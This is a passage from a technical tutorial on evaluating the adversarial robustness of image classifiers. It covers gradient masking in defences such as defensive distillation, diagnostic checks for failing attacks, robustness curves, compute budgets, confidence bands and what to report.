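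Suppose the right label's logit exceeds each wrong label's by 5 in the ordinary network and by 500 in the distilled one. Each wrong label's probability is then e⁻⁵ (about 0.007) times the right label's in the ordinary network and e⁻⁵⁰⁰ (about 10⁻²¹⁷) times in the distilled one. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the distilled network's wrong-label probabilities to zero. Each entry in the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy with respect to the logits is either a wrong label's probability or minus the sum of those probabilities, so the gradient is also zero and PGD does not move the image.

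In the defence's original tests on MNIST, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. A robustness curve based on the attack at T = 100 would be almost flat.

The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the gap in logits, which the softmax cannot flatten. Larger logits lower the threshold for the trade-off constant c, and the search over c adjusts to that. The attack succeeded on every image against the distilled networks. Its mean l2 distance to the closest target was 1.7 on MNIST and 0.36 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.36 and 0.17 without distillation. Distillation may have moved the decision boundary somewhat further away, though some of the increase could be attack error. The distilled networks were still much less robust than they had appeared under earlier attacks.

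### Other defences that hide the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018. Seven of them relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. The paper describes three causes and a remedy for each:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
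|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing or wrong | The defence replaces each brightness value with yes-or-no answers to whether it exceeds certain levels | Run the real defence forwards, but use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| The gradient is random | The defence changes the image at random before classifying it | Average the gradient over many random changes |
| The gradient vanishes or explodes | The defence runs a long optimisation on the image before classifying it | Rewrite the image in terms of other variables so that the gradient need not pass through the optimisation |

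With these remedies, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Without added adversarial training, six of the defences were 0% to 9% accurate under attack, and the other was 55% accurate. Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, which did not obfuscate gradients, was 47% accurate.

A gradient can also be correct and still be a poor guide. In *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025), the network's last layer compares an image's features z with a stored point w for each class, using the tropical distance

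$$d(z,w)=\max_i(z_i-w_i)-\min_i(z_i-w_i).$$

If the differences are 3, 2.9, 1 and −2, the distance is 3 − (−2) = 5, and its gradient depends only on the 3 and the −2. A step that lowers the 3 may raise the 2.9, which then becomes the maximum. The attack can alternate between these coordinates without making progress.

The adapted attack replaces each maximum with a sum over all the coordinates that exceed a threshold, and treats the minimum in the same way. Carlini and Wagner had solved the same problem in their l-infinity attack with a similar sum. These were the success rates on MNIST:

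| Network and last layer | Standard attack | Adapted attack | Standard attack, ten starts | Adapted attack, ten starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, linear | 97% | – | 100% | – |
| LeNet5, tropical | 61% | 72% | 73% | 98% |
| Modified LeNet5, linear | 97% | – | 100% | – |
| Modified LeNet5, tropical | 42% | 63% | 59% | 87% |

The attack has no radius limit, so any success rate below 100% is a failure of the attack. The tropical layer may still add some robustness, since with ten starts the mean distance on LeNet5 was 1.26 for the tropical layer under the adapted attack and 0.94 for the linear layer. But the attack still missed 2% of the images, so it may also have overestimated distances on the others.

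### Three checks

Pintor and colleagues re-examined seven defences, using 100 test images for each. They identified what had gone wrong in the original attack, repaired it, and also ran APGD with two different losses. The table gives robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models:

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | Repaired attack |
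|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients rounded to zero | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | Tiny gradients, too few steps | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
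| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejected inputs | Attack got stuck in that class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The distilled network is an MNIST model. If its radius of 0.5 is in the l-infinity norm, no classifier could reach 95% robust accuracy at that radius, because an attack could turn every image the same grey, and the classifier would then label only about a tenth of them correctly.

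With no limit on the radius, a working attack must succeed on every image, because the permitted region contains images with every label the classifier gives. The Carlini-Wagner attack can be checked by its overall success rate, and l-infinity PGD by running it at radius 1 with a step size to match. Pintor and colleagues ran this test on ten images per model, and the original attack on the distilled network failed on all ten.

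They also tested six well-regarded newer models, and APGD failed the check on every one. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. Later measurements suggest that the problem was more serious for some models than others. On a model by Stutz and colleagues, the unlimited attack failed on all ten images, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was apparently 90%. For what is probably the same model, Scionis and colleagues report 0%. On a model by Rebuffi and colleagues, the unlimited attack failed on four or five of the ten images, depending on the loss, and robust accuracy was 64% or 65%. Scionis and colleagues report 61.9% for a model by the same group, a difference that a sample of 100 images could easily produce. Failing the check proves that the attack can get stuck, but not that it gets stuck at the radii of interest.

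One test is to run the attack for longer. If the curve of robust error rises, the shorter run had not finished and overestimated some distances. The ensemble in the table had a robust accuracy of 48% after ten steps of PGD and 0% after 100. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini advises at least 1,000 iterations, because shorter attacks take much more care to get right.

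The attack's loss history can also show that a run stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss so far and flag the run if the last ten iterations contribute at least 1% of the total improvement. But an attack can also stall at a poor solution. PGD makes no progress on a distilled network however long it runs, and extra iterations hardly helped it on Marro and Lombardi's small CIFAR-10 networks.

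If a second attack finds a shorter perturbation for any image, the first attack's estimate was too large. The second attack should differ in the part most likely to fail, such as the loss. On the distilled network, changing only APGD's loss lowered robust accuracy from 99% to 0%. Neither loss is safer in general, since the logit ratio did much worse on the detector and on the model with a rejection class.

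Athalye and colleagues list related warning signs that a gradient attack is failing: an attack without access to gradients beats it, a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, or random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. If random sampling also finds nothing, that is only weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion trials.

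A bug can cause the same symptoms. In 2022, Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks returned the last point of the run even when only an earlier point was adversarial. This happened on 23% of the images for k-winners-take-all and 33% for the random transformations. Recording the closest adversarial example found during the run avoids the problem.

### Planting an adversarial example

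An attack can pass all three checks and still be too weak. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may lower robust accuracy even if none of their alarms goes off. Evaluations that include attacks tailored to the defence can also be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke thirteen defences whose authors had tried such attacks.

A more demanding test gives the attack a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build one for each test image as follows:

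1. Keep every layer of the model except the last.
2. Draw random points well inside the ball of radius ε around the image, and others exactly on its surface.
3. Train a new linear last layer that separates the two groups perfectly, and scale it so that the logits have the same range as before.
4. Run the original attack on the new model.

Each surface point is now an adversarial example for the image, so an attack that finds no adversarial example within ε has failed. The difficulty of the test can be measured by running a purely random search with about as many queries. If random search succeeds as often as the attack, passing the test is only weak evidence that the attack works.

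The original attack failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The stronger attacks that broke these defences passed the test.

The test also works for methods that estimate the distance to the decision boundary. In the new model this distance is at most ε, so any estimate above ε must be too large. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the original last layer may cause problems for the attack that the new one does not.

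### When the error differs between models

Comparisons between models go wrong when an attack overestimates distances by a larger percentage on some models than on others. If the percentage were the same for every distance on every model, all the curves would stretch to the right by the same factor. They would keep their order, and every crossing would remain, at a proportionally larger radius.

The next table gives the robust error of three invented models, with the radius in brightness levels out of 255. The attack finds the exact distances for model A but overestimates every distance by 50% for models B and C.

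| Radius | A, true and estimated | B, true | B, estimated | C, true | C, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Model A is more robust than B at all four radii, but the overestimate makes their estimated curves cross between 6 and 8. It also hides a real crossing, since the true curves of A and C cross at 6 but the estimates put C ahead at all four radii. Neither estimated curve needs to have a plateau or a jump, so their shapes would not reveal the error.

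The crossings that Risse and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 differ in how much estimation error would overturn them. At 8/255, the estimated robust error is 0.92 for the adversarially trained model and 0.91 for the model with margin regularization for several norms. Risse and colleagues conclude that the regularized model is preferable at this radius, although its robust error was 16 points higher at 1/255. Both figures at 8/255 are lower bounds, so the order would reverse if PGD missed about one percentage point more error on the regularized model than on the other. An even smaller difference could be enough, because the published figures are rounded.

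An error of that size is quite possible. On two other small CIFAR-10 networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD missed between one and two points. The regularized model's curve rises by 17 points between 4/255 and 8/255, or about four points per brightness level. If it rose evenly, overestimating the distances near 8/255 by an extra 3% would hide one point. The curve probably flattens towards the top, so the error needed to hide a point may be somewhat larger, but it is still small compared with PGD's mean overestimate of 19% on Marro and Lombardi's networks.

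These two models are therefore tied at 8/255. The robust-loss model, at 0.73, has a much safer lead. A second attack could test the tie with little compute, because it would need to run only on the images on which PGD failed at this radius, about 900 for the regularized model and 800 for the adversarially trained one.

### A bend at the training radius

The robustness curves of two models, one for MNIST and one for clothing images, bend near 0.1. Risse and colleagues interpret the bend as a possible sign of overfitting to the training radius, but a failing attack could produce a similar bend.

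The search over the radius may cause the bend at 0.1, although the clusters it creates when it starts from 0.3 lie just above 0.15 and 0.075. Repeating the search from a different starting radius would show whether the bend comes from the search or the model, since it should move only if it comes from the search.

Gradient masking is harder to exclude. Both models were trained with adversarial training as well as margin regularization, and adversarial training can produce gradients that mislead the attack used in training. Carlini describes this for training against a weak single-step attack, where the network's gradient comes to point in the wrong direction near each image but nothing else changes. If something similar happened here, there could be many adversarial examples within 0.1 that PGD finds only when it is allowed to search a larger radius. Training another model at radius 0.2 would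 not distinguish the explanations, because the bend would probably move to 0.2 in either case.

A better test starts from the adversarial examples just beyond 0.1 and searches inwards, using a different loss and many restarts. If the distances stay above 0.1, overfitting becomes the more likely explanation. These networks are small enough to try an exact solver at radius 0.1. If the solver proves that most of the images have no adversarial example within that radius, the low part of the curve is real.

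### Can a cheap attack rule a model out?

Unequal attack error also limits a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues proposed in 2026 for checking whether a new model B is more robust than an established model A. Suppose an evaluator has already measured A with their largest ensemble of attacks, which uses 12,000 queries per image. The evaluator first attacks B with the 4,000-query ensemble, on the same images and in the same norm. If B's robust accuracy is already below A's at every radius, the evaluator can reject B and skip the other 8,000 queries per image, because more queries can only lower B's robust accuracy.

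Their example compares model A, trained against l-infinity perturbations, with model B, trained against perturbations in three norms. At a perturbation size of 8/255, A has a robust accuracy of 66.7% after 12,000 queries, and B has 36.0% after 4,000.

The argument correctly predicts how the two models would rank if both received the full 12,000 queries. It doesn't prove that A is truly more robust, because A's figure is also an upper bound. With T for true robust accuracy and E for the estimates, the attacks establish only that

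$$T_B \le E_B < E_A \quad\text{and}\quad T_A \le E_A.$$

T_A could still be smaller than T_B. Ruling this out requires a lower bound on A's robust accuracy above E_B, which only a certificate or an exact solver can provide.

In the example, the ensemble would need to have missed adversarial examples for more than 30% of the images on A. That is hard to believe, especially since AutoAttack gives almost the same figure for A, 66.5%. The shortcut is riskier when A masks its gradients. The original attack on k-winners-take-all gave a robust accuracy of 67%, while Pintor and colleagues measured 48% for an adversarially trained model. By these figures, k-winners-take-all appears more robust, but the repaired attack reduced its robust accuracy to 9%.

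Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of only gradient-based attacks does not evaluate such defences faithfully. Anyone who uses the shortcut should therefore test the established model most thoroughly, because an error in its curve can lead them to reject every better candidate that follows.

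## How much computing and how many inputs does a curve need?

Rejecting a model after 4,000 queries per image instead of 12,000 saves 80 million queries on a test set of 10,000 images. This is five times the total a simple PGD curve requires, but the Carlini-Wagner attack at its most thorough uses as many queries as this saves on about 22 images.

### The cost of one image and of ten thousand

An iteration of either attack normally takes two queries: a forward pass and a backward pass. The total per image is this number multiplied by the numbers of iterations, runs and targets. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 queries per second for illustration, but the real speed depends on the network and the hardware.

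| Setting | Calculation | Queries per image | Queries for 10,000 images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, as in the comparison of penalties, nine targets | 20 × 10,000 × 2 × 9 | 3,600,000 | 36 billion | 42 days |
| The same with one target | 20 × 10,000 × 2 | 400,000 | 4 billion | 4.6 days |
| Carlini's code, one target or untargeted | 9 × 10,000 × 2 | 180,000 | 1.8 billion | 50 hours |
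| Carlini-Wagner, Risse and colleagues | 10 × 1,000 × 2 | 20,000 | 200 million | 5.6 hours |
| PGD, strongest settings of Marro and Lombardi | 50 × 5,000 × 2 | 500,000 | 5 billion | 5.8 days |
| PGD, Risse and colleagues | 20 × 40 × 2 | 1,600 | 16 million | 27 minutes |
| Ensemble of Scionis and colleagues, smallest | fixed budget | 4,000 | 40 million | 1.1 hours |
| Ensemble of Scionis and colleagues, largest | fixed budget | 12,000 | 120 million | 3.3 hours |

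For the two classic attacks, these figures are upper limits because many runs stop early. The figures for Risse and colleagues are also based on the default run lengths of the older Foolbox version that they probably used. Under the defaults of Foolbox 3.0.2, the same ten search steps would take 200,000 queries per image. Risse and colleagues ran their attacks on two consumer graphics cards and list the amount of computing that robustness curves require as a limitation of their work.

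Trying every target class is impractical when there are many. ImageNet has 1,000, so Carlini and Wagner approximated the closest and farthest targets by drawing 100 classes at random. The sample includes the class with the nearest boundary only about 10% of the time, so this method usually overestimates the distance to that boundary.

Attacks that make the same number of queries can take different amounts of time. In the l-infinity tests of Cinà and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Foolbox's basic iterative method and AdvLib's PGD both used about 1,990 queries per image, but the first took two and a half times as long, probably because only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own radius. Carlini and Wagner made their l2 attack 10 to 100 times faster by attacking images in batches of hundreds on a graphics card.

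### Where to save

The obvious way to reduce computing is to run fewer iterations, since 1,000 were nearly always enough for Adam on the networks of Carlini and Wagner. With Carlini's code, using 1,000 iterations instead of 10,000 reduces the number of queries for 10,000 images from 1.8 billion to 180 million. However, in 8% of cases a longer run would have found a clearly smaller distance.

The short runs can be checked on a sample of the images. Running the full 10,000 iterations on 500 randomly chosen images takes another 90 million queries, which brings the total to 15% of the original number. If the long runs shorten the distances by only 1% or 2%, the short runs are good enough for most purposes, but if the reduction is 20%, all the images need longer runs.

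It also helps to save the smallest perturbation found so far at regular intervals during each run. Scionis and colleagues did this every 10 queries, so one run shows what the curve would have been at every smaller budget. A curve that is still rising near the end needs more iterations.

AutoAttack stops early on the images that it breaks, so the number of queries it needs depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues report averages between 183 and 7,566 queries per image at a single radius. These averages roughly fit 200 queries for an image that AutoAttack breaks and 9,800 for one that it doesn't. If AutoAttack breaks half the images on average across the radii, a curve with ten radii takes about 50,000 queries per image.

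Starting at the largest radius cuts this to less than 12,000. AutoAttack then runs at each smaller radius only on the images it broke at the previous one, because an image that survives at one radius is counted as surviving at all smaller radii. The resulting curve is still a lower bound on robust error. It misses only the cases in which AutoAttack fails at one radius but would have succeeded at a smaller one.

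### Two kinds of error

Using fewer images also saves computing, but it increases sampling error, which arises because the test images are a sample from a larger population. Sampling error can move the curve of robust error up or down. Adding images does not reduce attack error, which can only lower the curve.

Let R̂(ε) be the curve that the attack would give for the whole population, and R̂ₙ(ε) the curve for n images drawn independently from it. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between them at any radius:

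$$P\Big(\sup_{\varepsilon}\big|\hat R_n(\varepsilon)-\hat R(\varepsilon)\big|>t\Big)\;\le\;2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to α and solving for t gives a band that contains the whole curve R̂ with probability at least 1 − α:

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The last column gives the usual 95% interval for one radius chosen in advance, at a robust error of 0.5, where this interval is widest:

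| Images | Band for the whole curve | Interval at one radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.136 | ±0.098 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | ±0.031 |
| 5,000 | ±0.019 | ±0.014 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | ±0.010 |

The band is wider because it has to hold at every radius at once. Its width does not depend on the network, the norm or the number of pixels. Halving the width takes four times as many images.

Suppose the true robust error rises linearly from 0 at radius 0 to 1 at radius 10/255, and the attack overestimates every distance by 20%. At radius 6/255 the true robust error is 0.60, but the attack would give 0.50 if it were run on the whole population. With 1,000 images the estimate will probably fall between 0.457 and 0.543, and with 10,000 between 0.486 and 0.514. With a million images it would be almost exactly 0.50, still 0.10 too low.

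The lower edge of the band is still a valid lower bound for the true curve, because the true curve lies on or above the attack's curve. If 1,000 images give an estimate of 0.50, the true robust error is at least 0.457 with 95% confidence. The upper edge is not a valid upper bound for the true curve.

With a strong attack, extra queries are often more useful for testing more images than for strengthening the attack further. Twelve million queries are enough to run the largest ensemble of Scionis and colleagues on 1,000 images or the smallest on 3,000. Testing 3,000 images narrows the band from ±4.3 to ±2.5 percentage points. Using the largest ensemble instead lowers the measured robust accuracy of ImageNet model I3 in l2 by 1.3 points and doesn't change that of CIFAR-10 model C6 in l-infinity. With a weak attack, the attack error can be far larger than either band, so improving the attack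 should come first.

The formula assumes a random sample, and the first images of a test set may not be one. Carlini and Wagner used the first 1,000 MNIST test images, and MNIST's creators describe the first 5,000 as cleaner and easier than the rest. A claim about only the 10,000 images of a particular test set has no sampling error if the attack has run on all of them.

### Comparing two models on the same images

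Images that are easy to attack on one model are often easy to attack on another. If both models are tested on the same sample, an unusually easy sample raises both curves, and much of the sampling error cancels in the difference between them.

Suppose that at some radius an attack breaks 500 of 1,000 images on model A and 470 on model B, and that 450 images are in both groups. Only the other 70 images tell the models apart: 50 fail only on A and 20 only on B. The difference in robust error is (50 − 20)/1,000, or 3 points. Writing a and b for the two shares, 0.05 and 0.02, the standard error of the difference is

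$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.07-0.0009}{1000}}\approx 0.0083.$$

The 95% interval is therefore 3 ± 1.6 points, and A is probably the less robust model under this attack. With a separate sample of 1,000 images for each model, the interval would be 3 ± 4.4 points, which includes zero. Separate samples would need about 7,200 images per model to match the precision of the shared 1,000.

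This interval applies to one radius chosen in advance. To compare whole curves, one can repeatedly resample the images with replacement, keeping each image's two distances together, and recompute the difference between the curves each time. The spread of the results shows how much of the difference could be due to the choice of images.

Very small differences remain uncertain even when the models are tested on the same images. On the 1,000 images that Scionis and colleagues used, AutoAttack and the largest ensemble rank two ImageNet models in opposite orders in l2, but the models differ by only two images under AutoAttack and one under the ensemble. Using the same images also doesn't correct for an attack that works better on one model than on the other.

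### From distances to a curve

The following procedure works for both classic attacks and for any combination of attacks:

1. Choose the norm, the images and the largest radius of interest before running anything.
2. Classify the unperturbed images. Give each misclassified image a distance of 0 and do not attack it.
3. Attack the remaining images and save the closest adversarial example from any point in any run.
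4. Classify each saved image again and measure its distance from the original directly.
5. If there were several attacks, targets or restarts, keep the smallest distance for each image.
6. If no attack succeeded on an image, record its distance as "larger than the limit" and keep it in the total.
7. Sort the distances and draw a curve that rises by 1/n at each one, stopping at the limit.
8. Add the confidence band, and run the diagnostic checks before interpreting the curve.

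Step 6 is easy to get wrong, because many programs average only the successes. In an invented example with a search limit of 2, an attack succeeds on eight of ten inputs, at l2 distances of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2, and fails on the other two. The mean in the last row counts each failure as 2, so it equals the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, up to the limit.

| | All ten images | Failures dropped | Misclassified image dropped |
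|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error at radius 0 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Robust error at radius 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.44 |
| Robust error at radius 1 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.67 |
| Robust error at radius 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Mean distance, capped at 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Dropping the two failures lowers the mean from 0.80 to 0.50 and removes the plateau that would have revealed them. It can also put the curve above the true one. If the true distances of the two images were 1.5 and 1.8, the true robust error at radius 1.2 would be 0.8, but the curve without them would already be at 1. The median is a safer summary than the mean because it does not depend on the limit as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the images.

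The same effect appears in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of penalties, which averages distances over successful attacks only. With the change of variables and the farthest target, a penalty based on probabilities had a mean distance of 2.93, about half the logit penalty's 6.03. But it succeeded on only 18% of the instances, while the logit penalty succeeded on all of them.

Dropping the misclassified images is a legitimate choice if the report states it. Carlini and Wagner did so on ImageNet, where they attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. If e is the error rate without perturbation and S(ε) the curve for the correctly classified images, the full curve is

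$$R(\varepsilon)=e+(1-e)\,S(\varepsilon).$$

With an error rate of 20%, for example, a value of 0.50 on the restricted curve corresponds to 0.60 on the full one.

An extra attack that needs little computing can often replace a failure with a finite distance. Foolbox has one attack that fades an image towards grey, using bisection to find the least fading that changes the label, and another that tries other images from the dataset. Both end with an image that the classifier mislabels, so the distance is valid, though usually much too large. The failure rate should still count every failure of the main attack.

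### What to report

Someone who wants to reproduce a curve needs the following details:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Norm and pixel scale | An l2 distance of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 127.5 on a scale from 0 to 255 |
| Model weights and preprocessing | Two networks with the same training method can have different curves |
| Number and choice of images | They determine the band and where the curve starts |
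| Library and version | Default settings differ between libraries and between versions of the same library |
| Iterations, step size and early stopping | Short runs overestimate distances |
| Search steps and starting value of c or the radius | They set the range that the search can cover |
| Restarts, targets and random seeds | They change both the cost and the distances |
| Failure rate and largest radius searched | They show where the curve ends and why |

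Publishing the distance for each image is better still, because readers can then redraw the curve, add their own attack's results and make paired comparisons with other models. They also need to know which distance belongs to which image, so Cinà and colleagues store a hash with each result, a short code computed from the image's contents. Anyone with the same images can compute the same codes and match them to the results, even if the images are in a different order, and nobody has to redistribute images that may be under licence.
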